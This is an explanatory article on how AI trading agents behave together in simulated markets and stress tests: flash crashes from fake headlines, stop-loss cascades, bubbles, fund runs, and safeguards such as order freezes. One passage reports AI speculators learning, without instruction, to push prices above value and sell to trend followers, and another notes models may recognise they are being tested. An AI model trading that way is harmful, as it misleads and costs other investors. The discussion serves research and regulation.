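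Such experiments can measure immediate effects well. The fund whose sale of 100,000 shares moves the price by 0.1% could toss a coin each time to decide whether to buy or sell that amount. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, it would need 25 trades if the price otherwise varies by about 0.05% in the minute after a trade. Measuring the effect over a whole day, when the price might otherwise vary by 1%, would take 10,000 trades, or about forty years at one a day. Slower reactions, such as a rival copying the strategy or a lender cutting credit, are therefore much harder to detect.

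A firm that traded this way every minute could also notice within half an hour that its trades were moving prices twice as much as before, and reduce its limits. In August 2007, some funds might have learned this way that their usual buyers were leaving.

But the trials measure only the effect of trades of the size the firm tries. In the example with borrowing, a random sale of 100,000 shares moves the price by 0.1%, while the second group of funds sells only after the price has fallen by 2.5%. Thousands of such trials would measure the 0.1% very precisely but would almost certainly never cause the second group to sell. Wager and colleagues keep their noise small to avoid disturbing the system, and describe what they measure as a local effect. They can combine local effects into a curve only by assuming that feedback is simply added to whatever the model would otherwise have predicted.

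Extrapolating the results linearly to larger trades can overstate or understate their effect on prices. In ordinary markets, price impact grows roughly with the square root of an order's size, so an order 100 times as large moves the price about 10 times as far, while a linear extrapolation predicts 100 times. When buyers have withdrawn, linear extrapolation may understate the impact. Schmitt showed that using a linear model when the true response is curved adds an error that does not shrink as the number of trades grows.

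Fifty firms could randomise their trades together, perhaps under a regulator's supervision, and measure their joint effect on a calm day. But they would all have to sell everything during a market panic to find out what happens then, and the experiment could cause the crash it was meant to study. Schmitt recommended randomising only small exposures, where law and ethics allow, and using simulations to study what many similar traders do together.

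## Hundreds of AI trading agents in a simulated market

Researchers can use a simulation to start a panic among hundreds of trading agents without costing anyone money. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) did this with LLM trading agents, programs in which a large language model reads news and prices and decides what to buy or sell. They first tested the models one decision at a time, as a careful developer might, and then put hundreds of agents that decided the same way into one market. Comparing the two stages shows how much a developer could have learned from testing single decisions.

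### One account at a time

The three models were gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini below). Wang and Saxena gave each of them 108 market snapshots. In every snapshot the agent held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, which it either had just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. The price had moved by one of nine amounts between −6% and +6% in the past five minutes. Each snapshot contained either no news or one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered every snapshot three times with an order to buy, sell or hold.

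With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 100% of cases and Luna sold in 77%, nearly always the whole position. Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of the cases where the price had just dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its shares were newly acquired, but sometimes sold if they were at a loss.

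Changing the headline made little difference. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline reported the chief executive's resignation or a cut in the company's forecasts. They did the same when the prompt imitated a trading team with analysts and a risk manager.

Selling is defensible for a single account. It costs almost nothing to sell 300 shares after reading that a company may have falsified its financial statements, while holding them through a real scandal could be expensive. A developer might object that the models acted on one unsourced report, but would see no sign of a crash in their answers.

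### A hoax that one model remembered

Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release in 2000 that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything in response, every time. Their responses differed for a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, which falsely reported explosions at the White House, and for a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of these cases. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation.

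Those figures for the 2013 tweet come from a version that said "the President" instead of "Barack Obama". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of 162 cases. In 98 of the 116 cases where it didn't sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Changing the name raised the share of cases where it sold to 96%.

A tester who replayed only the original tweet would have wrongly concluded that Gemini usually recognizes fake news. Gemini probably recognized this tweet because its training data included reports about it. Tests that replay famous crashes have the same weakness.

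Testers can run each historical case twice, once as it happened and once with the names, dates and amounts changed. A large gap between the results suggests that the model remembered the event, while a small gap is weaker evidence that it did not, since the model may recognise the story despite the changes. Luna stayed cautious when the name was changed, so its caution probably rested on more than memory of the tweet. But it sold every time it was shown the Emulex release, so its caution about one hoax was a poor guide to how it would treat another.

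### Four hundred agents and one headline

The simulated market has one stock, which is worth $100 throughout, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. Each second the price moves by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount,

where λ is the price impact. It starts at $0.0004 a share and can rise fivefold as recent price swings grow, because buyers also became scarce during the turmoil of May 2010. Value traders, who know what the stock is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, and sell when it is above.

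These numbers allow a rough check by hand. If someone sells R shares a second, the price should stop falling once the value traders are buying as many, at about R/80 dollars below $100. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so it should lower the price by $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation, it lowered the price by 2.6%.

Each agent manages 300 shares for one small investor and decides once every 240 seconds, the time a published design called TradingAgents took to reach a decision. The agents start their cycles at different times. During the run, they buy or sell with the probabilities measured in the snapshot test, without consulting a language model. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

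Ten minutes into the hour, 14 out of 15 agents, on average, receive the fake headline about the SEC. DeepSeek agents then caused crashes at these rates:

| Agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 | 100% |

The rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these. In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes, fell to about $91 when the orders arrived, and recovered within minutes. When the market had 400 agents, investors ended up on average 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 position.

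A single agent that sells 300 shares in a calm market lowers the price by 300 × $0.0004, or 12 cents. Its owner gets about 6 cents a share less than the starting price, or $18 less in total. Four hundred agents own 120,000 shares, as many as the program that lowered the price by 2.6%, but they sell nearly all of them within one four-minute cycle. They sell about 467 shares a second, which would lower the price by $5.80 under the rough rule. The average fall in the simulation was 9.6%, because the orders arrived in bursts and each swing in the price made the next order move it further.

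The sales would have been costly even if the bad news had been true. Wang and Saxena cut the stock's real value by 8%, and 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who had held on, although any one of them would have done well by selling alone.

The headline crash is not necessarily a run-away feedback loop. Luna's agents ignored price changes, so none of them reacted to another's sales, yet they crashed the market about as often as the others. Their crashes came purely from crowding, with many agents selling at once. A developer could have roughly predicted this from the snapshot test by multiplying the chance of a sale by the number of shares and the number of agents, but the test could not supply the number of agents.

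### Selling because the price falls

DeepSeek and Gemini agents also reacted to prices, which creates a feedback loop. Wang and Saxena removed the headline and let the 120,000-share program start the fall. The 2.6% drop became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% of runs with 300. Gemini agents bought some shares as the price fell, but 800 of them still caused a crash in 92% of runs.

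A larger program, which sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, about as far as shares fell on 6 May 2010. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents to the market deepened the fall to 13.8%. With 400 of them it reached 17.3%, and 800 took it to 23.7%. Luna agents made no difference. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the fall grew to 35.9%.

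Each model gave only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and position. To test how much this small sample affected the results, Wang and Saxena redrew the nine answers at random 30 times. The 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the large crash by a similar amount each time, producing falls of 15.8% to 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. Gemini only occasionally sold on price alone, so a difference of one or two answers could decide whether the whole market crashed. A developer would have needed many more snapshots to measure a tendency that looks minor in a single account.

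### What stopped the crashes

Wang and Saxena then added safeguards one at a time. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average deepest falls were:

| Safeguard | Fake headline | 120,000-share sale | 220,000-share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
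| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The simulated market uses the pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks, which stops trading when the price stays too far from its average over the last five minutes. The pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. During the largest sale, it started about twice per run and prevented part of the extra fall.

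Requiring a second source stopped the agents from acting on the fake headline but did not affect sales prompted by prices. The requirement also works only if the sources are independent. When a copied report fooled half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The four historical hoaxes came through channels such as a wire service and a hacked news account, so a simple check of the sender would probably have let them through.

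The order freeze worked best. It stops agents from sending new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and the position limit prevents it from holding more than 300 shares. These rules operate outside the language model and use only prices and holdings, which a broker can see, so nobody needs to know how the model reasons or whether the news is true.

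Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. None of the seven systems with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

One drawback of the freeze is that the agents' ordinary trades sometimes trigger it. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. It also protects the market only if most agents have it. If half of 400 agents had no safeguards, those 200 could probably still crash the market, since 200 agents were enough to do so in 92% of headline runs. A firm therefore cannot guarantee a stable market by installing a freeze on its own agents, but it can keep them from adding to the selling.

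### Stop-loss cascades

A small change to the loss limit led to crashes: when agents used stop-loss orders to sell their shares at a 3% loss, instead of just ceasing to trade, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The order freeze did not help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the freeze and the stop-loss orders in place, the 220,000-share sale led to a collapse in all 150 runs.

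A simplified example shows how this becomes a run-away loop. Suppose investors bought at different prices, so that each $1 fall in the price brings another ten agents to their stop-loss level. After a $1 fall, ten agents sell, and each order lowers the price by 12 cents, for a further fall of $1.20. That triggers twelve more sales, which lower the price by another $1.44, and so on. Each fall is 1.2 times the one before, so the loop gain is 1.2.

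With only five agents per dollar, the gain would be 0.6, and a $1 fall would grow to $2.50. But price impact in this market can rise fivefold when prices swing, so each order might move the price by 60 cents, raising the gain to 3. The value traders buy too slowly to prevent this. When the price is $3 too low, they buy 240 shares a second, less than one agent's order.

A test on one account would favour the stop-loss, because it limits the investor's loss to little more than 3%. An agent that only stops trading leaves its owner with shares that may keep falling. The ranking reverses when hundreds of agents hold the same stock, so a developer who relied on the single-account test would choose the more dangerous safeguard.

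The simulation has a real precedent in the crash of October 1987. Before that crash, investors had put $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance" formulas that sold as prices fell (Kohli, 2026, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*). The simulated collapses were more extreme. In a real market, bargain hunters would probably rush to buy a sound company at half price, though on 6 May 2010 some shares briefly traded for a cent.

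### Changing the assumptions

Wang and Saxena repeated the experiment under different assumptions, mostly with DeepSeek's measured decisions. These are some of the crash rates after the fake headline:

| Setting | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |
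| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Price impact stays constant | 0% | 100% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since agents from different firms would not all take exactly four minutes to decide. When cycles are drawn at random between one and ten minutes, the orders spread out and the value traders can absorb more of them. Varied timing raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but adding only 200 agents still took the market from fairly safe to almost certain to crash, with 600 agents crashing it in 97% of runs.

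Splitting each sale into smaller orders had a similar effect. With four orders per sale, 200 agents caused no crashes, but 400 caused one in every run. Deeper markets also took more agents to crash. When the market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed it in every run.

The evidence that a danger point exists was therefore much stronger than the evidence for where it lies. The results are useful to someone choosing safeguards, because the order freeze and the limits together kept every fall within about one percentage point of the level without agents. They are much less useful to a regulator who wants to know how many agents a particular stock can safely have.

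The "five types of investor" were agents whose prompts had an extra sentence describing the owner as, for example, a retiree or a momentum trader, who follows price trends. This variety made the headline crash rarer with 200 agents. Luna had ignored price changes under the plain prompt, but with the five prompts, the momentum traders among 400 Luna agents sold as the price fell, and the 120,000-share sale turned into a crash in every run. A developer who had tested Luna thoroughly under one prompt would have learned little about this risk, and the agent's owner can usually change the prompt at any time.

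Wang and Saxena also checked whether the measured probabilities were a fair substitute for a live model. They had Luna make each decision anew in the ten minutes after the headline, which took about 10,000 calls. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 with 400, consistent with the original method. This supports the main results, but it is a weaker check on price-driven selling because Luna hardly reacts to prices.

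The simulation's largest omission is human traders. Its value traders follow a formula that always values the stock correctly at $100, and they never run out of money or leave the market. Human traders might recognise a hoax, or read the company's denial, and buy sooner. They might also withdraw, as many firms did in May 2010. In the simulation with 400 agents, halving the number of value traders nearly doubled the price fall caused by the largest sale, to 31.6%. The simulation therefore cannot show whether human traders would make the real danger smaller or larger.

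### AI advisers with a share of the whole market

Kohli simulated a slower danger, in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The simulation runs in daily steps and uses real returns for 20 large American stocks from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of the stocks, adjusts its client's portfolio and applies automatic risk rules. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% sell half their holdings after a 15% loss. The agents follow programmed rules, and Kohli used measurements of real language models to decide how similar their views should be.

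In a simplified version of the model, the loop gain is

g = π × ε × α × λ/D.

Here α is the share of the market that the agents manage, π is the fraction of that money under a risk rule, ε is how much the rule sells for a given fall, and λ/D is the price impact in a market of depth D. The gain reaches 1 when α reaches a critical share of D/(πελ). Above that share, any fall triggers selling that causes a larger fall, and the cycle repeats.

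The full model did not reach that point at any market share Kohli considered realistic. When agents managed 1% of the market, they caused a fall of at least 0.62% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. At 5% the figure was 1.41%, and at 15% it was 2.16%. The falls grew steadily, without the sudden jump that Wang and Saxena found between 100 and 300 agents.

Much of this difference comes from the assumptions about price impact. Kohli assumed that impact grows only with the square root of the amount sold, which makes cascades weaken as they grow. Wang and Saxena assumed that impact is proportional to the amount sold and increases in turbulent markets, which makes cascades stronger as they grow. The evidence for the first assumption comes mainly from ordinary trading, and the evidence for the second from crises. Which one a tester chooses can largely determine whether a danger point appears in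 the simulation. Kohli also capped the agents' daily trading and included a market-wide halt after a 7% fall.

Kohli's agents still made fast crashes worse. In a replay of the 2020 pandemic crash, agents with 10% of the market deepened a fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they reduced the fall by 1.5 points because they sold early and bought again before the bottom. Constant monitoring and immediate trading also made the worst falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as they were with an automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client monthly.

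An ordinary check of market statistics would have missed this. Annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

Replacing the dominant AI supplier with ten equal ones changed the worst price falls by only 0.2%, well within the margin of error. Varying the settings of the risk rules cut these falls by 52%, and adding slower trading and a cap on the agents' daily volume brought the reduction to 63%. In Wang and Saxena's market, too, mixing three models barely changed the headline crash rate. Having more suppliers does limit the damage when a fault affects only one of them. Corrupting one supplier's views lowered prices by 1.05% when 80% of agents used it, compared with 0.19% when 10% did.

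Like Wang and Saxena, Kohli left out people who might anticipate the agents' trades. Such traders could buy when the agents are about to sell too cheaply, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse.

### Bubbles among agents that know the right price

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) adapts a classic test of human traders, in which participants buy and sell a share over a series of rounds. In this version, language models made every trading decision. Each market had 20 agents, all running on the same model, and each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round while cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. The prompt included this information and a promise to buy back every share for 14 after round 20.

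Some of the 14 models nonetheless produced large bubbles. Ouyang and Sui measured mispricing as the average squared gap between the price and the true value of 14. It was 114 for Llama 3.1 70B, a typical gap of almost 11 units, but 0.05 for the later Llama 3.3 70B, a typical gap of about 0.2. Tests of one version of a model can therefore fail to predict how the next will behave.

Ouyang and Sui also ran mixed markets, with 12 agents from each of two models. Pairing a bubble-prone model with a steadier one often reduced the mispricing, but sometimes the steadier agents ended up in a bubble. Llama 3.3's score rose from 0.05 in markets of its own copies to 8.3 in mixed ones, so a developer who tested it only against itself would have thought it almost perfectly stable.

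The agents' written reasoning suggests why knowing the right price did not prevent bubbles. During bubbles, the agents more often described the share as overpriced and planned to sell it to a later buyer. This plan can be sensible for one trader if others are doing the same. Prompting agents to follow price trends raised the price from 16.96 to 22.28, while prompting them to give trends less weight lowered it to 15.44. Firms could use the second kind of prompt as a safeguard, but unlike an order freeze, it works only as far as the model follows it.

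These markets contained no humans and traded only once per round, and several of the models were old when the results appeared. The results therefore support the claim that groups of agents can behave unlike their members more strongly than the claim that today's models would create bubbles. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different situations, including bank runs and the renewal of short-term debts. All seven models it tested had coordination failures, and the same remedy helped some models much more than others.

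### How close are real markets to this?

Professional traders do not expect agents to replace them soon. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported their reasons in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, including the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders have an interest in not being replaced, but their caution is consistent with the low use of autonomous trading that British firms reported in October.

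Some of their managers are considering a faster change. According to *AI could shrink trader roles*, which cites market heads at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm, one near-term question is whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes major American banks giving agents roles in trading, treasury and wealth management.

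Small investors may be the first to use AI trading agents in large numbers. The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) said in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May. It also announced built-in agents that can trade for customers around the clock. Users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*), so many of these agents will share a model.

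The 1,500 agents that always crashed the deeper simulated market would be about 1% of those accounts. But to cause a similar crash, they would need to hold the same stock, with about $30,000 in it on average, and sell on the same news within a few minutes. Many accounts are probably smaller than that, and some may never trade. Robinhood could estimate the risk much better than outside researchers because it can see how many of its customers' agents hold each stock and how quickly they react to news, though it cannot see agents at other brokers that hold the same shares.

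## Central banks' simulations and system-wide stress tests

The results of a market simulation can depend heavily on which agents it includes. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had two kinds of AI investor decide whether to keep their money in the same fund. Programs that learned by trial and error withdrew all their money from a sound fund, while language models left theirs in. The language models' decisions became hard to predict when the fund was neither strong nor weak.

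### The redemption game

Fifty investors each own one share of a fund. Twenty of them never act. The other thirty decide, all at once, whether to redeem their share for 1 in cash or stay until the fund's investments mature. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because it is selling in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear that cost. If W investors redeem, each of those who stay receives

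2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments.

Suppose θ is 0.6. If everyone stays, each investor gets 1.2, which is more than the 1 they would get by redeeming. If 20 redeem, staying pays exactly 1, and if 29 redeem, it pays 0.79. An investor does better by staying if fewer than 20 others redeem, and by redeeming if more do. Economists use games like this to explain bank runs, in which people withdraw money from a sound bank because they expect others to.

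When θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody else redeems, so everyone should redeem. Once θ reaches about 0.77, staying pays more than 1 even if all 29 others redeem, so nobody should redeem. Between those levels, a full run and no run are both possible in theory.

Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk, in which the investments succeed with probability θ and otherwise pay nothing. If θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, an investor who stays has an 80% chance of receiving 2. The average payoff is 1.6, the same as without default risk, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave the same way in both versions.

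| Strength θ | Theory | Learners, no default risk | Learners, default risk | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | Either | All redeem | All redeem | Split |
| 0.56 to 0.77 | Either | All stay | All redeem | Split, with fewer redeeming as θ rises |
| 0.77 to about 0.85 | All stay | All stay | Mostly redeem | All stay |

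Anand and colleagues also tested each kind of agent as the only active investor, without default risk. Both kinds redeemed from a weak fund and stayed in a sound one, correctly switching at about 0.5, so a developer who ran only this test would have passed both.

### Why the learners ran

The learners used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. For each level of θ, a learner keeps one score for staying and another for redeeming. After each game it updates the score of the action it took:

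new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff.

The algorithm usually takes the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random to explore, and it does so less often as training goes on. Anand and colleagues made 25 training runs of 500,000 games each.

At a θ of 0.8 with default risk, the score for staying should stay near 1.6. Each default pays nothing and cuts the score by a tenth. Four defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 1.05, and a fifth lowers it to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming always pays. Five in a row happen about once in 3,000 attempts, but the training includes thousands of attempts. From then on the learner redeems, so it rarely observes the fund doing well again and the low score is not corrected. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

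Each learner that leaves then makes the fund sell assets at a discount, which lowers the payoff of the learners that stay and so reduces their scores too.

At a θ of 0.8, the learners first learned to stay in the fund and only later drifted towards a full run, so a tester who stopped early would have seen a stable fund. Learners that gave more weight to new results drifted sooner, and the slowest had hardly begun to redeem when training ended.

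Small changes to the fund also shifted the θ at which the learners switched from redeeming to staying. When a failed fund paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, this threshold fell by about 0.2. When all fifty investors were active and the fund could run out of cash, they redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.95.

The hot stove effect can arise without other investors, because a learner alone in the fund would suffer the same defaults. A developer would probably find the problem by testing one learner with default risk for long enough, and could reduce it by making the learner keep exploring. Anand and colleagues accept that this would give more accurate scores but consider endless exploration unrealistic, because training costs money.

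### Identical models, different answers

Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-0528 for the language models. They called the model separately for each investor, with the same prompt and a low-randomness setting, and recorded its written reasoning.

Default risk made almost no difference, because the models calculated the average payoff instead of learning from losses. They correctly calculated how many others would have to leave before redeeming paid better, but the prompt gave them no basis for predicting how many would leave. At a θ of 0.55, some models stayed because they expected investors to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, assumed each investor was equally likely to stay or leave, or planned for the worst case. All of these approaches are reasonable, and tiny numerical differences between calls were enough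 to switch the model from one to another.

A developer who asked the model once would learn little about how thirty copies of it would behave together. Suppose that each copy has a 40% chance of redeeming, independently of the others. On average 12 of the thirty redeem, but the number usually falls between 7 and 17. When θ is 0.55, staying no longer pays off once 14 others redeem. Investors who stay could therefore come out ahead in one run and lose out in the next, even though the fund and its investors are the same.

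In their research summary *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggested a possible remedy. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, all thirty adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming if the estimate fell below some threshold. In one run at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because of differences in their estimates, not their reasoning.

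This made the outcome more predictable but did not remove the danger. The threshold is about 0.57 by the paper's formula, so many investors still leave a fund of strength 0.55, although it would repay them all if they stayed. The result also suggests that the original experiment may exaggerate the disagreement between models, since real investors rarely all have exactly the same information.

Fewer models redeemed when the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund or money. Anand and colleagues guess that financial language makes the models more cautious. A firm that tested its model on the abstract version would have underestimated the withdrawals.

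### Speculators that plan ahead

None of the agents in the fund game can profit by misleading other investors. The Knowledge at Wharton article *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (13 October 2026) describes a 2025 working paper by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI speculators can do so. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* lists the participants in their simulated market: a few well-informed speculators, trend followers who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct wrong prices.

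The speculators learn by trial and error, like those in the fund game, but they can also plan for how a trade today will change the market they face tomorrow. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) explained that when news raised the true value of an asset, they learned to buy together and push the price above that value, while the trend followers bought too. Then they sold and let the price fall back. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and they did not communicate. In the slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) described the fall as a "crash-like reversal".

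Suppose, for example, that good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102, and that trend followers give the market a loop gain of 0.5, so every dollar of price movement becomes two. A speculator that considers only the news has no reason to buy above $102, but one that plans ahead may gain by doing so, because the trend followers will double any rise it causes and it can sell to them before the price returns to $102.

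According to Luohan Academy, the speculators settled on this strategy when trend following was strong, so a tester who included only a few trend followers might have missed it. Goldstein reports that speculators that couldn't plan behaved differently, so a tester who used those would have missed it too.

The results of an earlier study by the same three researchers, which Jonathan Hall cited in his 2024 speech, also depended on the settings. Goldstein reports that AI speculators earned more than they would have in full competition when the market contained either little or a lot of random trading, but not when it contained a moderate amount. A tester who tried only a moderate amount would therefore have found healthy competition. With little random trading, the speculators traded cautiously because they had learned that others would punish aggressive trades. With a lot of it, bad luck had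 taught them to avoid aggressive trading, much as defaults taught the learners not to stay in the fund.

A regulator who tested the ECB fund with language models would conclude that a strong fund was safe from runs. If the regulator tested it with learners and default risk instead, they would conclude that it was not safe, and both experiments would be sound. To choose between the results, the regulator would need to know which types of AI the investors use. Anand and colleagues therefore want firms to disclose the types of AI they use and how they train them.

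Even that would not be conclusive if a real fund had both kinds of investor, a case that Anand and colleagues left to future research. If the fund had a strength of 0.6 and half of its thirty active investors were learners that redeemed, only five of the language models would also have to redeem for staying to no longer pay better. In the earlier markets of Ouyang and Sui, steady models ended up in bubbles when mixed with others, which is a reason to test such mixtures instead of averaging the results for each kind.

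### Fifty firms and one scenario

A central bank can ask real firms what they would do instead of simulating them. Banks have taken part in stress tests for many years, but these tests usually cover one kind of firm and leave out how others would react. The Bank of England (2024) ran a "system-wide exploratory scenario" that covered many kinds of firm at once, and described it as the first exercise of its kind in the world.

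About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and the clearing houses that guarantee trades. They accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (British government bonds). The Bank also spoke to about 20 other firms.

The scenario covered ten business days after a sudden worsening of geopolitical tensions. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, so the price of existing gilts fell. The extra interest investors demanded to hold the bonds of creditworthy companies rose by 1.3 percentage points. A medium-sized hedge fund defaulted, and sovereign wealth funds announced that they would hold less government debt. The Bank made the market moves faster, broader and longer-lasting than those in recent crises.

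According to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the first round began in November 2023. Each firm worked out its losses day by day and reported what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and looked for incompatible plans. It then made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' planned actions, raising the extra interest on corporate bonds further and making borrowing harder. In the second round, after June 2024, the firms reconsidered their plans under these conditions.

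In the exercise, pension schemes, insurers and funds faced about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for cash or other assets to cover possible losses on their positions. Many firms expected to be able to borrow more from banks in the repo market, where they borrow cash for short periods against bonds, but the banks planned to tighten their terms and generally not to lend extra.

A stress test of one firm would miss a funding shortfall caused by conflicts between firms' plans. Suppose five funds each plan to borrow £1 billion from the same bank, which intends to lend only £2 billion in total. Each fund passes its own test because it assumes it will get the loan, and the bank passes because it assumes it can refuse. Someone would have to compare their plans to find the £3 billion shortfall.

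The market for sterling corporate bonds did worse. Several kinds of firm wanted to sell at the same time, banks would buy only a limited amount, and other buyers would arrive too slowly. The Bank warned of a "jump to illiquidity", in which prices have to fall fast before anyone will buy. Some firms also sold assets to cut their risk as a precaution, although they were far from their limits. A test that checked only whether each firm stayed within its limits would have left out those sales. In *The SWES*, a speech for the Bank, Foulger (2024) said that firms can each behave rationally and still create risk together.

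The gilt market held up better. Sales and purchases roughly balanced, partly because funds that pension schemes use had built larger reserves after a crisis in 2022. But the Bank thought that if there had been more sales, banks would soon have become unwilling to buy more.

Two rounds can show that firms amplify a shock, but not by how much in the end. If each round of reactions is half the size of the last (a loop gain of 0.5), the original shock and the first two rounds make up 88% of the eventual movement, but with a gain of 0.9 they make up only 27%. An analyst who observed the 0.9 ratio could calculate the rest only if later rounds followed the same pattern, which would change if a firm hit its borrowing limit in the fourth round.

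The results also depended on what firms owned on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds then lent more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. When the Bank published its report in November 2024, they had become large net borrowers, so a cut in lending could have hurt them much more. The Bank presented the exercise as a way to understand how firms behave, not as a forecast.

### Programs as respondents

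The firms in the Bank's exercise reported what they expected to do, but in a real panic their managers might do something else. If a program made the decisions, a firm could run it on the scenario and record its orders, which would be better evidence than a manager's prediction.

A program can also answer many more times. Goldstein points out that researchers must recruit and pay people for each experiment, while experiments with AI agents can "be run over and over again". In the Bank's exercise, more than half a year passed between the start of the first round and the start of the second. If 50 programs ran side by side and each took a minute to decide, 100 rounds would take less than two hours. Regulators could then follow a chain of reactions to its end, vary the size of the shock and find the point at which a modest fall turns into a run-away loop.

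The simulations could also use much shorter time steps. A scenario that moves one day at a time cannot represent the crash of 6 May 2010, which began and largely reversed within about half an hour.

Goldstein adds that results from AI agents should carry over to real markets, because the agents do not know whether they are in an experiment. This argument is strong for the simple learners in the Wharton research, which receive only numbers, but weaker for language models, which sometimes suspect they are being tested or recognise a famous event. Regulators could reduce the problem by giving a model the same data feeds and tools as in live trading, but they would still have to invent the news.

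Critics can also object that the most important programs are private. A trading firm has good reason not to give its model to anyone, including a regulator who collects models from its rivals. A simulation that uses public models instead, as the ECB experiment did, leaves out each firm's instructions, data and risk limits. In Wang and Saxena's market, adding one sentence about the owner made some of Luna's agents sell as prices fell.

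Private models change as well, though most updates probably make little difference to how a firm behaves in a crisis. The regulator could repeat the simulation every night, but it would need the new versions promptly, along with each firm's current holdings and debts.

An exercise for a market with AI agents would also have to include people, because they invest in funds, lend to them, set their limits and can switch off their programs. A simulation of the programs alone would have missed the banks' reluctance to lend in the Bank's scenario, which came partly from managers' worries about whether borrowers would repay. The exercise would have to combine programs that answer in seconds with people who may need a day to respond.

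A scenario is also limited to what its designers thought of. The Bank based its scenario on past crises, firms' own stress tests, its models and its staff's judgement. It focused on interest rates and corporate debt, with a milder fall in share prices. Such an exercise could include a fake headline that makes hundreds of agents sell only if someone had thought of it first.

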